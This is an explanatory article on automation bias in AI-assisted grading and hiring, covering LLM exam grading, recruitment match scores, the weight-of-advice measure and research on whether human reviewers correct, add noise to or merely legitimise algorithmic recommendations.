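# Automation bias and algorithmic justifications in grading, hiring and other evaluations of people

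## How recommendations and stated reasons enter grading and hiring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when the available evidence, properly weighed, is against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation, but it now also matters for school records and careers because software helps judge people. A teacher marking an exam or a recruiter drawing up a shortlist makes an evaluative decision, a judgement of a person or their work that has consequences for that person. Many such decisions now begin with a recommendation, a score, ranking or pass/fail verdict that a tool shows to the person deciding. The tool often also shows an algorithmic justification, the stated reasons for the recommendation, whether or not those reasons produced it. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and makes or confirms the decision. A decision that departs from the recommendation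 is an override, and an override that corrects an error is a productive override.

### From rubric to grade

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes a workflow for grading university exams. The instructor supplies the questions, a rubric (the marking scheme) and, optionally, a few exams with human scores. Software splits the rubric into small criteria and caps the points for each. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then reads each answer and returns a score, a rationale for each criterion, feedback for the student and a confidence estimate. A second pass compares answers across the class and flags scores that look inconsistent, doubtful or unusual. The instructor reviews the results only after this second pass and can approve, revise or reject them.

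The instructor, though, reviews only the flagged cases, so a wrong score that raises no flag may reach the student without anyone rereading the answer. This system is also only a design, and a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot gets a score and a written explanation without the audit.

People also change scores through the wording of the prompt, which can shift grades across a whole class before a reviewer sees any of them. Sapkota and Murshed used six model configurations to grade about 28 discrete mathematics exams, once with strict instructions and once with instructions to be generous with partial credit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the generous prompt cut the average gap from the human graders' exam totals from 12.66 points to 8.00. But it also lowered the correlation with those totals from 0.58 to 0.34, so the scores were closer on average but tracked the differences between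 students less well.

### From application to shortlist

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the campaign group's tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. To set up a vacancy, the recruiter pasted in a job description and added criteria. When someone applied, the platform read the CV and produced a match score, which was a percentage on Manatal and a mark out of ten on Talenteria, with a short written summary of the candidate's fit. On Talenteria the recruiter could also set a threshold below which applications were supposed to go into a "Reject" folder, and add "knockout questions" that disqualified anyone whose answer fell short. Candidates who got through could face a synthetic video interviewer, and software scored those answers as well.

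According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, recruiters could move a candidate between folders at the time of the test but could not change the score. A colleague who later opened the file would see a low score beside an accepted candidate and might think the acceptance was a mistake. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override the match score, and that it does not intend the product to be the sole basis for hiring or rejection. Manatal did not reply.

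The scores were also unstable. One CV, sent to ten identical Legal Officer vacancies on Talenteria, received scores from 5.5 to 7.23. With a threshold of 6, the same applicant could pass or fail. The test was small and used free trials, and Talenteria has changed its models since, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

*Recruitment rewired*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, provides better evidence on what reviewers do with such a dashboard. ICO staff talked to more than 30 employers for it, all volunteers, between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers mostly used the tools early in the hiring process and where there were many applications. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* had around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

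Most employers thought of their tools as decision support because a manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how limited this review can be. The tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. In practice, the manager starts with the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. In a contrasting example, the recruiter reviews every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding, and the ICO accepts that as human involvement. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) outlines a process in which a score below the threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter can see the application.

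### Two kinds of stated reasons

The reasons shown beside a score can come from two different procedures. One, feature attribution, estimates how much each input moved the model's output. The simplest version changes one input, holds the rest fixed and runs the model again. If a candidate's score falls from 70 to 58 when the years of experience are removed from the file, experience gets credit for 12 points. More elaborate methods average over many such changes, because inputs interact. The result depends on how the model behaves, but it is still an estimate. When two inputs tend to occur together, there is more than one defensible way to split the credit between them.

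The other procedure is to have a language model write an explanation to accompany the verdict. One Talenteria summary described the candidate as having less than three years of relevant legal experience, which "lacks depth in human rights and legal advocacy". The score beside it was 7 out of 10. The summary did not explain how those shortcomings led to a 7, and Privacy International found that the wording of the summaries varied between identical candidates. Such an explanation can be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that drove the output, but an unfaithful one reads just as well.

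Privacy International also did a rough manual test of how much one criterion affected a score. When its testers added proficiency in an official United Nations language to the criteria for a Manatal vacancy, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV named no language qualification. English is one of the six official languages, which may be why. A recruiter reading only the platform's summary could not have learned how much the criterion changed the score.

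### How common this is

There are decent surveys of how many teachers use AI for grading. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a representative poll of 545 US schoolteachers in April and May 2026, 62% had used AI for their work, and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, which is about 9% of all teachers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found a similar share in its 2024 international survey of lower secondary teachers. Its report *Teaching for today's world* gives an OECD average of 36% using AI at work, of whom 26% used it to assess or grade, again roughly 9% of all teachers. Use has probably grown since then, as the OECD notes. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported a higher figure for the United States, 16%, but Gallup and Ipsos worded their questions differently, so the gap between their figures is poor evidence of a decline.

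Teachers also use software for judgments other than grades. According to the Ipsos figures, more than a quarter of US teachers rely at least a little on AI-detection programs to decide whether work is a student's own. These programs' recommendations have serious consequences for students and are more common than AI grades. In the UK, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports autumn 2025 polling in which 39% of teachers used AI for school reports, where the written evaluation may matter more than any number.

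Teachers mostly work out for themselves how to use AI for grading and feedback. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from early 2026, 58% had no guidance on this (Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*).

The hiring figures are weaker. Gizmodo reports a World Economic Forum estimate that roughly 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening, a category that covers much more than match scores. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely, but the survey comes from Zinc, a company that sells background checks. The ICO also cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the following five years. Use is clearly widespread, but none of these figures measures how many rejected applicants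 had their applications read by a person.

### Bias, anchoring, aversion and sensible reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to overlooked warning signs, a belief that the machine judges better and, above all, people's preference for mental shortcuts. In one randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a favourable view of AI.

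Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies, including greater accountability, designs that slow people down, and "reliance drills" that test employees for over-reliance. They add that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them redo the work takes away some of that convenience.

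Anchoring is the tendency of a later estimate to move towards a number seen first, whoever supplied that number. A second marker who sees a colleague's 5, for example, will tend to give a mark closer to 5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias. The two are hard to separate in practice, but an experimenter can do so by keeping the number the same and changing its stated source. The distinction matters for remedies because lowering a grader's opinion of the software does not reduce an effect that any number would have.

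Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Sensible reliance means following the tool about as far as its record justifies and departing from it when the file contains a reason to. A recruiter who checks the file, finds no reason to disagree with an accurate tool and follows its advice shows no bias, even if the tool turns out to be wrong. A bad outcome is therefore not enough to diagnose automation bias, and researchers need to measure how much the advice changed the reviewer's judgment.

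### Measuring how far the advice moves people

For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a grader would give an essay 7, sees the tool's 5 and settles on 6, the grader has moved one of the two points towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the grader ignored the advice, 1 means the grader adopted it fully, and a negative weight means the grader moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, so researchers drop those cases. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. General practitioners given an AI's estimate of cancer risk, however, moved about 54%.

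Whether 0.5 is too much or too little depends on who is more accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as the generally rational weight for well-meant, independent advice, but that is right only when adviser and judge are equally good. Suppose that the grader's errors and the algorithm's errors each average out to zero and have nothing to do with each other. A grader who puts weight *w* on the algorithm then ends up with an error variance of

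(1 − *w*)² × human variance + *w*² × algorithm variance

and this is smallest when

*w* = human variance / (human variance + algorithm variance).

If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the algorithm's 1.0, the best weight is 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69.

| Weight on the algorithm | Standard deviation of the final grade's error, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
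| 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 (copy it) | 1.00 |

So a reliance of 0.5 is too low here and 0.9 is too high. Both fall short of the best result by nearly the same amount, but they still do better than the grader or the algorithm alone.

The best weight depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the tool marks one group's work a full point too low and the grader does not know it, the best weight for that group drops to 0.53. If the grader and tool tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both score polished prose too highly, the best weight rises. With these standard deviations, it reaches 1 when the correlation between their errors reaches two-thirds, and the human estimate then adds nothing.

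The average weight a grader gives the tool can also be misleading. A grader who copies the tool on 69% of essays and ignores it on the rest gives it the ideal average weight of 0.69, but the grader's errors have a standard deviation of about 1.18, which is worse than if the grader had copied the tool every time.

For yes-or-no judgements, researchers count how often people switch their answer to match the advice. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Across the 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct one in the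 other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 assessments, as the rate of automation bias.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong. Among cases where a correct expert received wrong advice, the share who switched to the wrong answer must be higher. But some experts whose first estimate was near 25% would have crossed that threshold on a second look even without the AI, and the study had no second round without it to show how many.

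The harmful switches also outnumbered the helpful ones even though the experts' estimates moved closer on average to the true percentage, with the average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure. A tool can therefore improve estimates overall and still worsen decisions that depend on a cut-off, such as a pass mark. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without a 10-second countdown, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

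### Why agreement alone proves little

Employers and schools rarely have a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation, but they can count how often the reviewer's decision matches it. A high match rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is rubber-stamping, because the tool and the reviewer will often agree if both are usually right. If a tool is right on 95% of pass/fail decisions, a reviewer is right on 90% without seeing its recommendations, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree 86% of the time without any influence.

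The agreement rate also does not distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. If the tool errs on 50 of 1,000 applications, a manager who accepts every recommendation without reading the files agrees with it 100% of the time. A manager who reads every file, catches half the errors and accepts every correct recommendation agrees 97.5% of the time. A log of clicks is not enough to tell the two apart. That requires either a set of recommendations known to be wrong or a record of the reviewer's own judgement from before the recommendation appeared.

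## Three views of what a human reviewer contributes

Most rules on automated decisions about people let a person make the final decision, but there is little agreement on what that person adds. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents on such oversight, including laws, bills and manuals. The policymakers who wrote them rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and mostly assumed that the reviewer protects the person being judged. Many psychologists and economists think that reviewers add more error than they remove. Green and other critics think that the reviewer mainly protects the organisation that chose the tool.

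### The reviewer as a safeguard

The case for review runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool misses things that matter to a decision, because they are rare, unrecorded or hard to put into code.
2. A person can notice these things, and can also answer for the decision and hear an appeal.
3. With the authority to override and an explanation of the score, that person will correct enough mistakes to make the decisions better.
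4. So a person should review the recommendation before it affects anyone.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price give several reasons to believe the first premise in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Training data contain few unusual cases, so a tool is weakest on unusual files. Software also lacks the tacit knowledge that people pick up from living among other people, and it works poorly with contested ideas. It cannot measure a "good employee" directly, so it has to use a measurable proxy.

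Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses punctuality to show how a proxy can mislead. Suppose that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often. A tool that counts lateness will score them lower even if they do the job better than their colleagues, but a manager who knows why someone was late can allow for it.

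The second premise is partly about fairness. Green describes teachers, judges and social workers as caught between the duty to treat everyone by the same rules and the duty to respond to each person's circumstances. A fixed rule serves the first duty well, but the second needs someone who can consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. An appeal is of little use without such a person. Crootof and colleagues add that societies have long had ways to question human decision-makers and find flaws in their reasoning, whereas an algorithm's failures can be hard to identify afterwards.

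Explanations are supposed to help with the third premise. Several of the guidance documents in Green's survey recommend them so that reviewers can understand how a tool reached its output, and much research on explainable AI is motivated by the same hope. If the stated reasons for a low score include "less than three years' experience" and the CV shows five, the reviewer can catch a mistake that the score alone would have hidden. But this works only if the reviewer checks the CV and the stated reason really did lower the score.

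Field evidence for this view comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. Faulty database queries then fed zeros into the model, so some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even in high-risk cases where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

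However, these workers could check a score against what the caller had said and the family's records. Many reviewers lack that kind of information, such as a manager who sees only a match score and a short summary. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the episode is weaker evidence about serious errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that a worker who departs from the score doesn't necessarily distrust it. The score estimates the risk of certain future events, but the decision to investigate also depends on the allegation itself, recent investigations and resources. Similarly, a hiring manager may accept that a candidate is the strongest on paper and still pick someone else because the team needs a different skill. An override can therefore be sensible even if the tool measured what it was supposed to.

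### The reviewer as a source of noise

Two examiners often give the same essay different marks, and one examiner may mark it differently on another day. This variation, which has nothing to do with the essay, is called noise. The second view is that a human reviewer puts back the noise that a formula had removed.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with a book comparing two ways of predicting how people will turn out. Formal methods, as Grove and Meehl define them, use an equation, graph or table to arrive at a probability, while informal methods rely on a conclusion someone reaches in their head. Meehl was himself a psychotherapist, and in a summary of the book he credited clinicians with abilities that nothing else could practically duplicate, but he thought straight prediction was a poor use of them. According to a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on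 Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, at most 5% of 136 studies found the clinician's informal method more accurate. Some of the rest were ties, but a tie still favours the formula if it is cheaper.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula doesn't even have to be a good one. A linear model multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds the results. In a proper linear model, a statistician picks the weights that best fit past outcomes. In an improper one, the weights are chosen some other way, most simply by making them all equal.

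Dawes tried both fitted and equal weights on 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He used their admission test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges to predict how the faculty would later rate them. Predictions from the fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the faculty's ratings when he tested them on students not used for the fitting. Predictions from equal weights correlated 0.48, and the admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19.

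The committee's figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only 23 students. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes both of the formulas' results. The department had also admitted all 23, partly because the committee rated them highly, so the ratings varied less than they would have among all applicants. This tends to lower a correlation.

Dawes's other comparisons are better evidence because the judges had not selected the people they were judging. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcome.

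| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients, judged by 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students, judged by 80 other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
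| Later faculty ratings at Oregon, judged by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

None of the students who predicted grades beat the equal-weights formula. Five of the 29 psychologists beat it, but none of them beat the fitted formula.

To build the imitating formula, researchers fitted a linear model to a judge's past judgments and then used the model in place of the judge. The model did better than the judge. Dawes found that random weights did about as well as the fitted ones on average, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. This weakens the obvious explanation, that the model did better because it applied the judge's policy more consistently. The judges' particular weights added little. Their useful knowledge was which direction each factor should count, for example that higher test scores are a good sign.

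Some simple mathematics explains why crude weights work. Put *M* factors on a common scale and add them up. The sum's correlation with the outcome is

(sum of the factors' correlations with the outcome) / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation among the factors themselves. Three factors that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another give 0.9 / √4.2, or 0.44, which is well above any one of them. Changing the weights makes less difference than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, even though they disagree about which factor matters more.

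Dawes argues that people are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' codings did. In this study, the doctors' expertise was useful for supplying the formula's inputs, which happens before the stage where a reviewer would step in.

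Dawes also made a moral argument. He had overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. He replied that a grade average records three and a half years of her work, and that nobody had shown that half an hour of conversation leads to a better or fairer choice. An exception also harms another applicant. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for.

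Put together, the argument is this:

1. People judge inconsistently and combine facts badly.
2. A formula that uses the same facts predicts at least as well, and usually costs less.
3. Reviewers cannot reliably tell which cases deserve an exception, so their overrides of a good tool do more harm than good.
4. So people should choose what to measure and let the tool combine it, or decide only the kinds of case in which they do better than the tool.

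Economists have taken up this line of work. Tim Harford, who writes about economics for a general audience, retells Dawes's crudest example in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026). The rule predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue, and it was right about 40 of 42 couples. Green cites research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public officials do. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule a hiring test.

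Evidence from American courts, where judges see a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial, supports the third premise. According to Green, judges in several places often overrode recommendations to release people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a proposed way of dividing the cases, in which a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person, depending on how accurate each is likely to be. In one medical study, sorting cases this way gave more accurate diagnoses than either the doctors or the software alone.

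It is less clear how far this applies to today's grading and hiring tools. Dawes limited his conclusion to cases where the person and the formula have the same codable information, so it doesn't cover a teacher who knows that a student copied the essay, or a recruiter who has phoned a referee. His formulas also predicted later outcomes, such as first-year grades, whereas an essay mark is itself the judgment and is usually checked against another person's mark.

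The tools have also changed. A linear formula always gives the same file the same score, but Talenteria's scores for the same CV varied between identical vacancies, so a reviewer who defers to that kind of tool defers to noise.

A tool that learns from past human decisions can remove their inconsistency but keep their prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applications, modelled on its earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. Dawes's formulas that imitate a judge would have the same problem, since they would copy any consistent bias in the judge's policy.

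### The reviewer as cover

Green accepts much of the evidence about bad overrides but draws a different conclusion from it. His argument is about what organisations do with the reviewer's presence:

1. Reviewers do not reliably catch a tool's errors.
2. Organisations still point to the reviewer as the reason why a doubtful tool is safe to use.
3. When the tool does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had little control over it.
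4. So a requirement for human review can protect a bad tool from scrutiny without protecting the people it is used on.

Green bases the first premise on experiments and field studies in which people discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, even after training. He also thinks the task is badly conceived. Organisations usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

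One of Green's main examples for the second premise is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but pointed to judges' discretion as the safeguard. It then upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult a score that may never change one.

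Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when the public objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff must review. An agency that uses both descriptions can credit the algorithm for good outcomes and blame staff for bad ones.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame despite having had limited control.

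Her cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots reacted wrongly. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not deny these mistakes, but argues that the system's design made them likely and that its certification covered the autopilot without covering the handover to a person.

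A teacher who approves several hundred machine-marked exams in an afternoon is in a similar position, formally responsible for every mark without the time to form a view of any. But the comparison is limited, because Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly after accidents that get immediate publicity. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample, a radiation machine whose overdoses became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A wrongly rejected applicant usually never finds out about the error, so there may be no public blame at all.

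Responsibility can also shift from the person to the tool. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The manager can then say the tool recommended the rejection, while the company says the manager decided. Crootof and colleagues add that a tool can make an undesirable or even illegal decision look like neutral mathematics. If so, the unsuccessful applicant faces a decision that seems objective and for which nobody takes full responsibility.

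Wilson and Caliskan (2025) go further in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* and doubt whether the reviewer's decision is the reviewer's own. They describe an experiment in which more than 500 people chose job candidates, some with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, participants picked mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, the figure was 90.4%. When it favoured non-white candidates, participants picked mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

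Wilson and Caliskan assume that people's choices without advice reflected their own beliefs and values. If so, the AI replaced those values with whichever bias the experimenters had given it. They conclude that people cannot adequately detect and correct such a bias, so rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. Someone who decides under an influence they cannot see is not deciding autonomously, even if they are free to choose either option.

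This is better evidence that the advice influenced participants than that it took away their autonomy. People often take advice without giving up their autonomy, and these participants knew they were getting it. But they could not easily see that the advice depended on race. When two candidates are equally qualified, accepting the recommendation can be reasonable in each case, and the discrimination shows only in the totals. This makes the problem worse for anyone who relies on individual reviewers, because a manager who fills two posts a year will never see the totals.

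Green would keep human reviewers, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the tool at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He leaves open how far better training and design could improve oversight, and he cites the Allegheny County study as a case in which staff overrode many errors. His last argument would apply even if oversight were perfect, because a reliable reviewer would make it harder to object to a tool that is unjust in itself. This argument matters more for police facial recognition, his main example, than for essay marking, where most objections are about accuracy and bias.

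### What evidence could decide

Part of this dispute is about values, and no experiment will settle that part. Someone could accept every number in Dawes's article and still believe that the young woman was owed a conversation before her rejection. Others would think it wrong to hold that conversation if it made the selection less accurate for everybody else.

The factual part begins with how many errors a reviewer removes and how many they add. Suppose a tool gets a share *e* of its pass/fail decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those and spoils a share *s* of the correct ones. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

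*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

A reviewer who catches half of a tool's errors can still make the results less accurate by overturning correct decisions. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer overturns more than 12.5% of the correct decisions. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, that limit is about 2.6%. The same reviewer can therefore improve the results of a poor tool but worsen those of a good one, which may explain some of the disagreement between people who have studied different tools.

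Six questions separate the three views, and each has a test:

- **Do reviewers correct wrong recommendations more than they spoil right ones?** Researchers can plant known errors among correct recommendations and count both kinds of override. Many corrections and few spoiled decisions would support the safeguard view, and the reverse would support the noise view. If reviewers hardly override at all, they are passing the errors through, as Green fears.
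- **Does the reviewer with the tool do better than the tool alone?** This needs the same cases and an independent standard, such as later job performance or the marks of a separate panel.
- **What happens to a bias in the recommendations?** The gap between groups can be smaller, the same or larger after review, and researchers can measure it before and after.
- **Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?** A fair test shows some reviewers the stated reasons and others only the score, and reports the results for right and wrong recommendations separately. Otherwise, a general rise in agreement could pass for an improvement.
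- **Are the stated reasons the real ones?** Researchers can change the factor that a tool blames and see whether the score moves.
- **Does an algorithm's involvement make a biased decision look fairer, or shift the blame for it?** Experimenters can describe the same decision to different people as the work of a manager, an algorithm or both, and ask how fair it was and who was responsible.

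## Do graders and admissions readers correct a wrong score?

The most direct test of whether teachers correct a wrong mark is an online experiment in Greece with 1,339 working teachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher marked one piece of student work in their own subject, which came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

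The suggested mark, a 5, was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI grading system had. A computer picked each teacher's version at random. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off in either case.

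| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh case, teachers' marks were further from the fair mark when they thought the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the 1.38-point gap when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues report 22% because they use the adjusted difference of 0.30, which accounts for the teacher's subject, county, age, education, usual leniency and a few other characteristics. Teachers were randomly assigned a label, so the adjustment should mainly make the estimate more precise, and the raw difference is well within the adjusted estimate's margin of error.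 The effect is modest either way. If nobody marked above 8, the average mark was about 6.6 with the colleague label and 6.4 with the AI label.

In the lenient case the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. Goulas and colleagues also report an analysis that pools both cases, in which the label's effect differed significantly between them. This is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

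### How much of the error comes from the AI label

Most of the uncorrected error would have remained without the AI label. Teachers left 1.58 points of error in place when a harsh score was attributed to the AI, and 1.38 points when it was attributed to a colleague. The label therefore accounts for 0.20 of the 1.58 points, or 0.30 with the adjusted figure, which is between an eighth and a fifth of the uncorrected error.

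Dividing each gap by 3 gives a rough weight of advice, assuming the teacher would have given the fair mark unaided. In the harsh case, the weight was 0.46 for the colleague's mark and 0.53 for the AI's. In the lenient case, it was 0.64 for the colleague's and 0.60 for the AI's. All four are well above the typical 0.3 for outside advice, even though this advice contradicted a checklist on the same screen.

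Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers corrected the generous marks equally well under both labels. "Equally badly" would be as accurate, since the gaps were larger than for the harsh marks no matter who had supposedly given the mark.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers anchored strongly on the 5 under both labels. This is likely, but every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so we can't tell how much of the gap was anchoring. Some teachers may have given partial credit for a wrong part, or counted one part for more than another. Others may have been unwilling to give a 2. In comments at the end of the survey, teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year.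 Generosity of this kind could explain why teachers were quicker to raise a harsh mark than to lower a lenient one.

The comparison between labels doesn't have this problem, because generous teachers were equally likely to see either label. The result also held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned a follow-up trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, with one group that would see no suggested mark and others that would see either a plain or an explained suggestion.

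Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong, so the results show how much of an error teachers remove but not how often they change a correct mark to a wrong one.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

In the harsh case, the AI label affected some groups of teachers more than others. The effect was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their own technological literacy highly. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero for older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology.

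Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents younger, better-educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The evidence for this is weak. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. The figures also compare how each group treated marks labelled as the AI's and marks labelled as a colleague's. Younger teachers could have corrected the AI's mark as well as older teachers and still show a larger difference between the labels, if they were better at correcting a colleague's mark.

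Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) filed the study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, before the survey began. Its public part describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, but doesn't mention the split between harsh and lenient errors or any subgroups. Researchers who compare many groups after the fact will usually find a few differences by chance, which is another reason for caution until these results are replicated.

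To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers to rate the ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility of whoever had given the 5. They then used mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a part that runs through a given rating and a part that doesn't. In the harsh case, 73% of the effect ran through perceived ability and 47% through perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated each one separately and the ratings overlap. A teacher who rates a grader high on ability will often rate it high on responsibility too, so neither figure isolates the effect of a single rating.

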